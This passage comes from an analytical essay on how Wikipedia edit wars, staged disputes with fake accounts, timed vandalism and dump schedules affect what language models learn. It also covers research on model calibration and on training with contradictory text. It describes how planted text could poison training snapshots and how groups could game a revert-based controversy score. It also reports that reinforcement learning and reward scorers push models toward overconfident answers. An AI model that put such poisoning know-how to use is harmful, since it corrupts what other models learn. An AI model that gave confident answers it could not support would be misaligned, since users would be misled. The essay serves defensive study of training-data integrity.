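The larger weakness is that both checks only filter claims that reverts have already flagged. They can remove evolution from the list but can't add the Egyptian sentence. To add it, a developer would need something like CLAIRE or a direct comparison of scholarly sources. If a program could reliably tell when scholars disagree, the developer would hardly need reverts for subjects that scholars write about.

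### Staged and hidden disputes

The errors so far have been accidental, but if a flag made models less confident, people would have a reason to trigger one deliberately. Suppose a company dislikes an accurate sentence about a product recall. At present it has to get the sentence removed, and other editors will probably put it back. With flags, the company would benefit even if the sentence stayed, because the repeated reverts would make the claim look contested. A staged dispute would work even if every copy of the article contained the correct text, unlike an edit timed to a snapshot.

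Fake accounts would make this easier, and people already use them on Wikipedia. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, quotes an editor who said the leader of the Croatian group had an "army of socks", meaning fake accounts. According to a research summary quoted by The Signpost (2024), the group used such accounts to make its policies seem to have grassroots support. People can also use fake accounts to imitate disagreement.

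The controversy score M offers some protection, since it weights each pair of opponents by the edits of the less active one. Suppose there are a accounts on each side, each with n edits to the article, and every account has exchanged reverts with every account on the other side. Then:

M = 2a × (a² − 1) × n

M is zero with one account on each side, 12n with two and 240n with five. It rises in proportion to the number of edits, but much faster with the number of accounts. Activity weighting therefore protects well against one determined person with two accounts but poorly against an organised group. It would help not to multiply by the number of people involved, or to count only accounts with a long record on other articles, although the second change would also exclude honest newcomers.

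A dominant group can also hide a dispute by blocking objectors, and activity weighting makes this worse because the earlier objectors are blocked, the less their reverts add to M. Suppose ten people object to an article, and each exchanges reverts with the same administrator, who blocks them after three edits. Their pairs weigh 3 each, and M is 11 × 27, or 297, far below the usual cutoff of 1,000. If all ten had been free to stay and make 30 edits each, M would have been 2,970.

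Protecting a page can hide a dispute too, because it stops opponents from reverting edits. Milder protection has less effect. The acid rain article was usually closed to anonymous editors, but Wilson and Likens found that bad edits continued nearly every day. A developer could treat protection itself as a sign of a dispute, though administrators also protect pages against ordinary vandalism. A high rate of blocks among people who disagree with the same few editors might be a better sign of a hidden dispute.

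Recent cases show how hard it can be to tell who is manipulating whom. Kharazian and colleagues thought that the Serbian Wikipedia had largely avoided what happened to the Croatian one. On 30 March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six of the Serbian Wikipedia's administrators and highly active editors from all Wikimedia projects. In *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) say that concerns about coordinated nationalist editing probably influenced the decision. In 2025, the Belgrade magazine *Radar* had reported that Serbian Wikipedia articles about anti-corruption protests used pro-government language.

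But the Foundation gave no public reasons for banning the six editors. An experienced editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six didn't seem to be connected, and that they included both supporters and opponents of the government. A long editing record didn't prevent a ban. The Serbian edition has more than 704,000 articles and only ten active administrators, so a few people can greatly influence what stays in them.

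Researchers also disagree about such cases. When the Anti-Defamation League published a study of antisemitism on Wikipedia, Klein told readers not to trust it. Grabowski, who had written an essay with Klein two years earlier, defended the study in a letter in The Forward, *Contrary to recent op-ed's conclusions, ADL report on antisemitism on Wikipedia*. Two historians who studied the same editors can't agree on how far the problem extends, so a program is unlikely to settle the question from a list of reverts.

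Advocates can change what an article emphasises without using fake accounts or false statements. Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, has made 125 edits adding accurate passages about animal welfare to articles on companies, politicians and other subjects. Other editors have little reason to revert a passage that is true and well sourced, so a flag based on reverts would probably miss these edits.

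A developer can correct some mistakes later, because banned users' contributions stay public. Once Wikipedia's editors have exposed a network of fake accounts, a program could remove the network's reverts and recalculate the flags. But doing this for every banned account would be a mistake, because on the Croatian Wikipedia before 2020 it would have removed the objections of the people who were right about Jasenovac.

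## What a snapshot holds when an article is in dispute

Developers who train on Wikipedia usually start from a snapshot that contains one revision of each article. If Wikimedia copies the article on Ilse Maren during the edit war over her birthplace, the snapshot will contain whichever city the last editor chose, either Riga or Tartu. Unless someone has added a dispute tag, nothing in the text shows that the other version exists.

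### How long each version stands

Suppose the Riga version stands for six hours on average before the memoir reader replaces it, and the Tartu version stands for two hours before the first editor restores Riga. A full cycle takes eight hours, and the article names Riga for six of them. A snapshot made at a random moment in the edit war therefore has a 75% chance of naming Riga. In general, if versions A and B stand for a and b hours on average:

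P(A) = a / (a + b)

The result depends only on the averages, so it is the same if some versions last ten minutes and others last all night. An eight-hour cycle gives each editor three reverts a day, the most the three-revert rule allows. The two editors could continue until an administrator stepped in.

How long a version stands depends on how quickly its opponents replace it, so the 75% doesn't measure the evidence for Riga. If the memoir reader began replacing Riga after one hour instead of six, Riga's share would fall from 75% to 33%, even though nobody had learned anything new about Maren's birth.

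The 75% doesn't appear in the training text, because one snapshot names only one town. Across 1,000 similar disputes, about 750 articles would contain the better-defended version, but the text about Maren would still give only one side. The view that developers should leave disputed text alone relies on the training text showing how opinion is divided, which it can't do when a single Wikipedia snapshot is the only source for a claim.

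### What more snapshots would add

A developer could combine snapshots from different months. If each one has a probability p of naming Riga, and they are far enough apart to be independent, the chance that n snapshots include both towns is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 75%, this gives:

| Number of snapshots | Chance that both towns appear |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 6 | 82% |
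| 12 | 97% |

These figures assume that the edit war lasts the whole period, but many are much shorter. With one snapshot a month, a two-day edit war has only about a 7% chance of being under way when Wikimedia makes the copy. Otherwise, the snapshots on either side show only which town the article named before and after the edit war.

A difference between two snapshots is also weak evidence of a dispute. If the article names Riga in March and Tartu in April, an editor may simply have corrected a mistake. Riga, then Tartu, then Riga again would be better evidence, because someone has restored a version that another editor rejected. But even during a continuous edit war, three snapshots would alternate like this only p × (1 − p), or 19%, of the time.

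For a developer who can download it, the full edit history is much more useful than twelve snapshots, because a program can add up how long each wording stood and count how often editors switched between wordings.

### Vandalism that outlives its removal

If Wikimedia copies an article while it contains bad text, that text stays in the snapshot permanently, even if it was in the article for only a few minutes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* examined whether someone could exploit this. It reports that in 2022 Wikimedia copied the English edition twice a month, and that each copy took nearly a day. The software went through the pages in a predictable order, so a person could have planted bad text shortly before it reached a particular article.

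The researchers estimated the risk from public records, without making any edits themselves, and told Wikimedia, whose own researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper appeared. In 18 months of edits to the English Wikipedia, about 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit they undid. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have got bad text into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles.

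They also examined 35 other language editions. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 editions were more exposed than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing of the copy is easier to predict. The risk also matters more in these languages because their training data often depends more on Wikipedia. For example, the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, learned entirely from Wikipedia in 104 languages.

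The researchers consider their method cautious, but they don't expect an attack to reach these rates in practice, since Wikipedia blocks vandals and limits how fast people can edit. The estimates also don't show how much vandalism the snapshots contained. Ordinary vandals aren't trying to get into a snapshot, so the standing-time model applies to them. If an article gets one bad edit every 100 days, and each stands for two and a half hours, a random snapshot has about a 0.1% chance of containing one.

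The 32% may include edit wars as well as vandalism, because the researchers identified reverts by searching editors' comments for typical phrases. An editor may use the same phrase to remove a joke or to restore Riga.

Because copying took nearly a day, a snapshot also never showed Wikipedia at a single moment. It could include an afternoon edit to one article but not an edit made to another that morning. Maren's article might name Tartu, while a list of people born in Riga, copied ten hours earlier, still included her. A program that looks for contradictions between articles would flag this pair even if editors had updated both pages within a minute of each other.

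### Random order and waiting

The researchers also estimated how much their two proposed defences, a random copying order and a waiting period, would help. They put the average time to detect vandalism on the English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If Wikimedia spread the copying randomly over 24 hours, they estimate that this would protect about 90% of articles:

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

This assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to put the bad text back after someone removes it.

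If the waiting period gave trusted moderators a day to correct the copy instead of five minutes, the share of bad edits caught would rise from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot. These percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so they exclude vandalism that nobody noticed.

Waiting works against vandalism because the first removal usually ends the matter. Once an editor has deleted the claim that Maren was born on Jupiter, few people will put it back. In an edit war, each removal leads to another reversal. Suppose the copy names Tartu, and the standing times vary randomly around their averages of six and two hours, with an equal chance of a switch in each minute that a version stands. The chance that the article names Riga T hours later is:

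0.75 × (1 − e^(−2T/3))

This is 55% after two hours and 75% after a day, and it stays at 75% after a month if the edit war lasts that long. Waiting only replaces the version from one random moment with the version from another.

Random order stops one side of an edit war from timing its last edit to get its version into the snapshot, but it doesn't resolve the edit war either.

The choice of trusted moderators could also determine which side of a dispute gets into the snapshot. On the Croatian Wikipedia before 2020, administrators were reverting accurate text about Croatia's fascist past. If Wikimedia had accepted corrections only from them, their corrections during a waiting period could have removed accurate sentences that were in the article when copying began.

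### The new export system

On 12 January 2026, Wikimedia decided to publish files from a new export system alongside the old ones, and to release both only once a month. The decision appears in *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikimedia's engineers plan and discuss their work. Under the old schedule of two snapshots a month, a two-day edit war had about a 13% chance of being under way during a snapshot. The monthly schedule cuts that chance roughly in half.

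The new system exports tables that Wikimedia's programs keep up to date from a record of edits, so it doesn't have to go through Wikipedia page by page. One table contains the current revision of every page and is updated daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. Another contains the full history. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* reports that a full export of the history took about 26 hours for the English Wikipedia and about three hours for the French one.

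The program can run this long without mixing text from different moments, because it can ignore every edit after a chosen cutoff. A prototype from early 2024 worked this way. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement an Airflow job that runs and publishes the XML dumps*, an engineer gives the program a single cutoff date for a whole wiki. The system now in use probably does the same, but the engineers' public notes don't confirm it. If it does, Maren's article and the list of people born in Riga would come from the same moment, and any contradiction between them would have been on Wikipedia at that time.

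A common cutoff wouldn't provide either defence, since it wouldn't randomise the copying or allow time for corrections. No published study appears to have repeated the 2023 exposure estimates for the new system, so it isn't clear whether the risk has gone up or down.

Many developers may not be using the new system anyway. Wikimedia now marks its older XML snapshots as deprecated on its download page and recommends the new exports. But when users asked about pages-articles, the file of current articles without their talk pages, an engineer replied on Wikimedia Phabricator that there was no plan to remove it from the old system. Only the files of all current pages and of full histories were being phased out. Developers most often want pages-articles, so the way their pages are copied may not have changed.

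The new system may matter more for finding disputes than for supplying article text. The old snapshots frequently skipped rows because of errors, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*. Even one missing row could hide Maren's edit war. If revision 3, which restored Riga, is missing, revision 4 appears to repeat revision 2's Tartu without undoing anything. The memoir reader's only revert then goes undetected, and so does the mutual revert that the controversy score M depends on.

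To prevent such gaps, the engineers designed a check that compares the stored history with Wikipedia's database, daily for recent revisions and monthly for all of them, and fetches whatever is missing. The data still had faults in early 2026. Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* lists duplicate rows for the same revision, duplicate page titles among the current pages, and a problem with the check's accuracy. A developer should remove duplicate rows by revision number before counting reverts.

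### Old and new versions in one corpus

A developer who downloads only one snapshot may still train on several versions of an article, because other websites copy Wikipedia and collections of web pages include old copies. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested which versions language models had learned best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited English articles, from April 2016 to April 2023.

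For each version, they calculated the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(i))

N is the number of tokens, and p(i) is the probability the model gave token i before seeing it. A model should have a lower perplexity on text that resembles its training data. The researchers averaged the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, and called the month with the lowest average the model's effective cutoff.

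Three models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from around March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia snapshot. The collection included that snapshot three times. The RedPajama models predicted versions from 2019 best, although their training data included a snapshot from March 2023. One Falcon model, trained on a corpus that excluded Wikipedia's own website, had its lowest perplexity on versions from around January 2020. It had learned from copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites.

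Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data for these copies, using an index of nearly four trillion tokens. They counted a document as a version of an article if its edit distance from that version was less than 20% of its length. They attribute the old cutoffs to the large amount of old text in new collections of web pages, and to programs for removing duplicates, which miss copies that differ slightly.

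Choosing a good revision may therefore achieve less than a developer expects. Suppose the editors of Maren's article have agreed to give both towns, and the developer trains on that revision. The corpus may still contain a dozen copies of older versions that give only Riga. The developer would need to remove those copies, or at least count them, to know what the model is learning about her. How a model weighs the different versions is a separate problem.

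Perplexity over a whole passage is too coarse to show which side of a dispute a model has learned. The researchers calculated it over the first 512 tokens of each article. A model might give "Riga" a probability of 70% and "Tartu" 10%. If each name were a single token and the other probabilities stayed the same, swapping the names would change the passage's perplexity by only about 0.4%. Comparing the two probabilities at the disputed word would be better.

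### What removing near-duplicates takes away

Developers remove duplicates because repeated text wastes computing power and makes a model more likely to memorise it. The effect on disputed claims depends on whether the program removes whole documents or repeated passages.

Two versions of Maren's article might each be 800 words long and identical except for the town. A program might compare them using every run of five consecutive words. If no run occurs twice within a version, each version has 796 runs. The change of town affects five of them, so the versions share 791 of 801 distinct runs, an overlap of about 99%. A program that removes documents with an overlap above 80% would delete one version. The choice may depend only on their order in the corpus.

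A developer who combined 12 snapshots to include both sides could lose the benefit at this stage, because the program would reduce them to a single version again.

A program can also remove repeated passages instead of whole documents, as was done with three-sentence passages in C4, a large collection of web text. If the program deletes only exact repeats, it will remove most of the second version of Maren's article but keep the passages where the town changed. The corpus will then contain a full article that names Riga and a fragment that names Tartu. This preserves the disagreement better than keeping one whole document, though the fragment may lack the context that explains it.

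Either method also discards how often each version appears. If forty websites have copied the Riga version and two have copied the Tartu version, removing exact repeats can leave one passage for each town. That is an improvement if the forty copies came from one careless source, but a loss if they reflect forty separate checks of the parish register. The program can't use the text to distinguish these cases.

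### Signals for choosing a revision

A developer doesn't have to accept whichever revision a snapshot contains. Wikimedia Enterprise offers bulk downloads, the latest revision of any single article, and a stream of every change as it happens. With the stream, a developer can decide article by article when to replace the old text.

One simple rule based on the service's revert-risk score is to accept a revision if editors seem unlikely to undo it, and otherwise keep the old text until the next revision. This should work well for the claim that Maren was born on Jupiter.

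In the edit war over whether Maren was born in Riga or Tartu, an accurate score should be high for both sides' edits, because someone will undo each one. The developer would reject every revision and keep whichever town the article named before the war began. If experienced editors received lower scores, the rule could instead favor the side with the longer editing record, and neither result would depend much on Maren's actual birthplace.

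A developer who can wait a few days doesn't need a prediction, because the history will show whether anyone reverted the edit. The score is mainly useful for someone who needs new text immediately, such as a company that keeps a search index up to date.

Wikimedia Enterprise marks articles that are likely to change often because they are connected to major news events. These edits may reflect changing facts rather than a dispute, so it makes sense to wait before calling a claim contested. The service also shows whether Wikipedia is asking search engines not to list a page. Articles less than 90 days old stay unlisted until an editor has reviewed them, so a developer could use this to leave out new pages that nobody has checked.

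The most useful addition to the standing-time model may be the number of watchers, people who have asked Wikipedia to notify them of changes to a page. A sample record from Wikimedia Enterprise lists 527 watchers for the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, so if a sentence stands for a week on that page, many people have had a chance to object. A week without a revert is much weaker evidence that Maren's birthplace is undisputed if her article has only two watchers and both are away.

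### Latest, delayed or longest-standing

A developer can choose the text by at least three reasonable rules: take the latest revision, the most recent one that stood for at least 24 hours, or the wording that was in the article for the most hours over the past year. The third rule adds together separate periods with the same wording, so the hours after each return to "Riga" count toward its total.

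The table compares the rules on five versions of Maren's article. In the first three rows, the article named only Riga before the events described.

| What happened | Latest revision | Stood for 24 hours | Longest-standing wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vandal wrote "Jupiter" an hour ago | Jupiter | Riga | Riga |
| Riga and Tartu have alternated all year, for six and two hours on average | Riga 75% of the time, Tartu 25% | Almost always Riga | Riga |
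| Editors agreed two months ago to give both towns | Both towns | Both towns | Riga |
| The number of her works in the museum went from 41 to 43 last month | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| A wrong date has stood unnoticed for years | The wrong date | The wrong date | The wrong date |

A snapshot that uses an article's latest revision has no protection against recent vandalism. Using the longest-standing wording instead protects strongly against vandalism, but that text can be badly out of date. This option is especially unsuitable when editors have just resolved a dispute, because it can bring back the one-sided sentence they agreed to replace.

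Requiring a revision to stand for 24 hours avoids most of these problems, but it heavily favors one side of an active edit war. If standing times vary randomly as before, about 1.8% of Riga revisions last at least a day, compared with 0.0006% of Tartu revisions. A Riga revision is therefore about 3,000 times as likely to pass, although the article names Riga for only three times as long as Tartu in total. Under this rule, a modest difference in how quickly two people respond makes it nearly certain which town the model will learn. Real editors sleep and go to work, so the exact ratio would differ, but a longer waiting period would generally strengthen the effect.

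The 24-hour rule also works poorly on busy articles. If someone changes a comma or a link every few hours, hardly any complete revision lasts a day, even though the sentence about the birthplace hasn't changed for years. The developer could instead apply the rule to sentences, using a program that tracks each one through the edit history. But an article assembled from separately chosen sentences may contradict itself. It might say that Maren was born in Tartu, then describe her return to "her native Riga", although no editor ever saved a version containing both.

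For most articles, the 24-hour rule seems the best of the three because it removes most vandalism and keeps nearly all updates. For articles in an active dispute, the developer should first check the history for wordings that editors have removed and restored. If editors keep switching between Riga and Tartu, no single revision will represent the dispute, and the developer has to flag the claim or hold back the article until the editors settle it. Holding it back would work for Maren if the editors of her article eventually included both towns, but articles whose disputes never end might never enter the training data.

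## What models learn from text that contradicts itself

Suppose a developer trains a model on biographies, museum pages and old copies of Ilse Maren's Wikipedia article. Some give her birthplace as Riga and others as Tartu, and the developer doesn't flag the dispute. People who would leave disputed text as it is expect the model to learn from these documents how uncertain it should be about her birthplace.

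### Why training rewards matching frequencies

During pretraining, a program scores the model's predictions with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose 100 documents contain the words "Ilse Maren was born in", and 70 continue with "Riga" and 30 with "Tartu". If the model gives Riga a probability of q and Tartu 1 − q, its average loss at that point is:

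L(q) = −0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to Riga | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.632 |
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 80% | 0.639 |
| 95% | 0.935 |

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

−0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q) = 0, so q = 0.7

With any number of answers, the best probability for each one is its share of the documents. Overconfidence leads to a high loss because the logarithm heavily penalises a low probability for an answer that does appear.

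This calculation assumes that nothing earlier in a document indicates which town will follow. If the sentence begins "According to the parish register", the model should learn to give Riga a probability of almost 100%. The 70% is therefore an average over many contexts. A user's question is another context, and it may resemble some of the documents more than others.

### A share of documents is not a weight of evidence

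The same 70 to 30 split can go with very different evidence. Suppose each of the 100 writers checked independently, each had a 60% chance of finding the right town, and the only candidates were Riga and Tartu. If both towns were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favor of Riga would be:

(0.6/0.4)^(70 − 30) = 1.5^40, or about 11 million to one

A model that gave Riga 70% would be far too unsure. But if all 70 writers copied the parish register and all 30 copied the memoir, there are only two pieces of evidence. If those are equally reliable, the model should give Riga 50%, so 70% is too confident. Another 700 copies of the register would push the model close to 96%. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models similarly mistake repetition for consensus when they receive documents along with a question.

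Frequency matching gives well-calibrated answers only if each answer's share of the training text is close to its chance of being right. That may be roughly true of trivia, but it seems less likely for contested claims, where one side may have more websites.

### Calibration over meanings

A model can express one answer in many ways, such as "Riga", "She was born in Riga" or "the Latvian capital", so the probability of a single token isn't a good measure of its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measure confidence by sampling:

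1. Ask the model the same question 50 times, with its normal randomness.
2. Group the responses by meaning. For most factual questions, a second language model does this.
3. Take the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence.
4. Check whether that group's answer is correct.

If 35 of the 50 responses mean Riga, the model's confidence is 70%, and the usual definition of calibration applies to that figure. This measure of confidence is closely related to semantic entropy, which describes how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings.

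Pretraining never scores a model on the meaning of a whole answer, so it isn't obvious why this kind of calibration should emerge. Nakkiran's group offers a three-step argument but fully proves only one of the steps.

It has been proved that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would reduce its loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of two-answer questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average loss from about 0.696 to 0.673.

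Next, they assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. They consider this plausible, and related theorems give it some support.

The remaining step is to show which adjustments are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Riga" answers less likely, it has to change the probabilities of its first few tokens. It can do this without knowing which town is correct, as long as it can estimate before writing how often it would answer Riga and how often Tartu. The researchers prove a weaker version of this step. They show that a small addition to such a model could make the adjustment, but not that training would find that addition.

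They tested the argument in more than 650 evaluations, using models from several families with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The evaluations used two sets of math questions and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well.

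This is good evidence that base models' uncertainty is meaningful. But the theory covers only questions that resemble the training text and whose answers follow the same patterns as that text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A contested claim that one side has copied across the web is much like a common misconception, and none of the four question sets was about disputed facts.

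### How calibration gets lost

Most people use models that have been trained further after pretraining, which often makes calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and clearly less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well.

Nakkiran's group compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the third, which was trained further on pairs of answers with one marked as better and was significantly miscalibrated. This difference is consistent with the theory, because only the first two kinds of training use the cross-entropy loss.

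*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also reports that the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning often favor confident ones, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it, which may be an effect of chat training.

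Step-by-step reasoning breaks calibration in a different way. A model usually can't predict its final answer to a long problem before working through it, so the argument for calibration no longer applies. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models reasoning this way on school mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts gave a different one.

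*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), however, found calibration errors above 30 percentage points in every base model it tested on mathematical reasoning, mostly from overconfidence. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then made the overconfidence worse. These results may differ from Nakkiran's because the paper used a harder kind of task or a different measure of confidence, but they are a reason not to assume that every base model is calibrated on every task.

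Developers can repair some of the damage. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), models fine-tuned on correct answers had an average calibration error of 3.4 points, compared with 13.5 after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning worked even on models that had already been through reinforcement learning. However, it requires someone to know which answers are correct, which is easy for school mathematics but impossible for Maren's birthplace.

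Users may not see a model's uncertainty, even when its probabilities are well calibrated. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) told models to choose between two actions with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 took the more likely action in all 23,040 of its immediate answers. That experiment tested whether models follow an instruction, so it provides little evidence about what they learned in pretraining. But a chatbot that did the same would answer "Riga" every time, and a user who asked once would not see the remaining 30% probability.

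### A corpus with one right and one wrong answer

Models often give a wrong answer less probability than frequency matching suggests, which would be half if half the documents were wrong. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training itself favors correct answers when right and wrong answers appear equally often.

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, one problem asks the model to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, which is 2x + 15. The wrong solutions were of two kinds:

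- A random error changes a step unpredictably, giving 2x + 11, for instance.
- A consistent false rule makes the same mistake every time. One rule multiplies only the first term in the brackets, so 3 × (2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the answer becomes 2x + 5.

The main measure compares the correct answer with every wrong answer that the program generating the errors could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong answer i))

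The sum covers all those wrong answers, but only one of them appears in the corpus. It appears once, as does the correct answer, so a model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%. A higher score means that training favored the correct answer more than its frequency alone would explain.

| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Pairwise test, random errors | Correct share, consistent false rule |
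|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

The last column includes only problems where both answers have the same length, because shorter text tends to get a higher probability.

When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability, nine points more than frequency matching predicts. On a second corpus, the figure was 59.4%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any model size. The smaller models have low scores in the first column because they spread much of their probability over wrong answers they had never seen, not because they favored the errors. Even on a related corpus with no false rule, the smallest model gave the correct answer only 64.1% of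 the probability, while the largest gave it 99.7%.

The usual pairwise test makes the effect look much bigger. It measures how often the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. The problems in the first two columns had 12 possible wrong answers on average. If a model gives 50% to the correct answer and divides the rest equally among 12 wrong ones, at about 4% each, the correct answer wins every comparison even though the model is just as likely to be wrong. At 86 million parameters, the pairwise test puts the correct answer 37.4 points above chance, about four times the nine points that remain after counting all the errors.

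Another experiment confirmed this. When Krestnikov used two false rules instead of one, the pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%, but the correct answer's share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Krestnikov had used that rise as the main evidence in an earlier version of the paper, and later withdrew the claim.

Models were more likely to favor a consistent false rule when more of the solutions followed it. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models assigned the false answer a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of comparisons. When 80% followed it, they did so in 90% of comparisons. Random errors were less damaging. With four different random errors for each correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer 36% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it had matched the frequency of correct solutions in the data.

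### Two coherent accounts

If these results carry over to ordinary text, training should reduce the effect of scattered vandalism but do almost nothing to resolve a dispute between two coherent accounts. A page that has Maren born on Jupiter and another that has her born in Paris don't support each other. But documents that give Riga as her birthplace may also describe her Latvian school and her Riga neighbours, while those that give Tartu may describe an Estonian childhood. Each account is consistent, so the number of documents on each side would probably determine how much probability each gets. False claims from an organised group, like the one that controlled the Croatian Wikipedia, would be harder for training to filter out than the different mistakes of many careless people.

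It isn't entirely clear what makes an account coherent enough to survive. One false rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct, but a model with 86 million parameters still favored the correct answer over it in 55.6% of comparisons. Krestnikov has no explanation for this result.

Models seem to favour the correct answer less when the wrong answers are predictable. In a later test of models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and the corpus contained one of them. When that wrong answer was chosen at random, the correct answer's share was about 55% to 57%. When a single digit in the problem determined it, so that the model could learn the pattern, the share fell to about 43% to 45%. The drop may mean that models moved towards the false system, or only that they became less sure of the correct answer.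 They still favoured the correct answer over the wrong one in the corpus.

Experiments on small models trained on mathematics leave several questions open. A model can work out the answer to an equation, but it can't derive Maren's birthplace from a rule. The correct and incorrect solutions in the experiments also came in the same format, whereas a parish archive and a fan page look different. Real accounts can contradict other facts too. The memoir gets Maren's age wrong as well, so a model might learn to rely on it less. When Krestnikov added cross-checks that exposed the false rules, the correct answer did better, but only the pairwise test was available for that experiment.

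Krestnikov also tried 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names consistently so that, for example, every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on equal numbers of true and altered paragraphs didn't favor the true ones. This supports the result from mathematics, but the altered paragraphs were longer on average, and a mechanical name swap is much cruder than a real historical dispute. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

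### What larger models do with conflicting biographies

Researchers have also given contradictory text to pretrained models. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued training four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half the people had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as which university they attended. For comparison, the researchers trained copies of the models on only one version of each biography.

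A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate what it would predict at each one. In both copies of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, predictions became steadily more certain up to about layer 40. After that, the copy trained on one version of each biography became almost completely certain, while the copy trained on two conflicting versions became less certain as competing answers gained probability. The other three models behaved similarly. Contradictory text can therefore leave measurable uncertainty in a model's predictions even without any flag, at least when the two versions are equally common.

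Other experiments suggest that what models learn doesn't depend only on how many documents support each claim. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each person five biographies in one style and five in another, with different facts in each style. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the biographies, then checked which version of the facts the model gave a higher probability. If style had no effect, each version would get the higher probability about 50% of the time. The version in newspaper style got it 60.7% of the time against social media style and 63.9% of the time against the style of a novel. The version with correct spelling got it 59.5% of the time against the one with poor spelling.

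Li's group thinks models learn such preferences from how often each kind of source agrees with the rest of the training text. If newspapers usually agree with it and novels don't, a model can reduce its loss by relying more on newspaper style. To test this, the group labelled biographies with the names of made-up newspapers. For some of the people described, other biographies supported one set of newspapers nine times as often as the other set. The model then favored that set even for people with no other evidence about them. When the group reversed the pattern for real styles, the model favored novels over newspapers.

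This is closer to weighing evidence than plain counting is, but the model learns which sources agree with the majority rather than which are accurate. Widespread copying could therefore strengthen the Riga claim in two ways, by adding Riga documents and by making the websites that copied the claim look reliable. Wikipedia's version of a disputed claim probably benefits too, since its style is formal and many other sites repeat it. If so, the town named in a Wikipedia snapshot matters more than its share of one document in a hundred would suggest.

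These were fine-tuning experiments on invented people, and Li and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to real data. Pham's group tried to change a model's answer by replacing part of its internal activity with activity from the copy trained on one version. At the best layer, this worked in 21% to 67% of cases with invented biographies, depending on the model, but in only 14% to 43% with real conflicts from *DYNAMICQA*.

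### How often a fact must appear

A model can match the frequencies of Riga and Tartu only if it has learned both, and it may not learn facts that appear in only a few documents. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that mentioned both halves of each fact, such as "France" and "Paris". The chance of correct recall rose almost linearly with the logarithm of that count (correlation 0.93).

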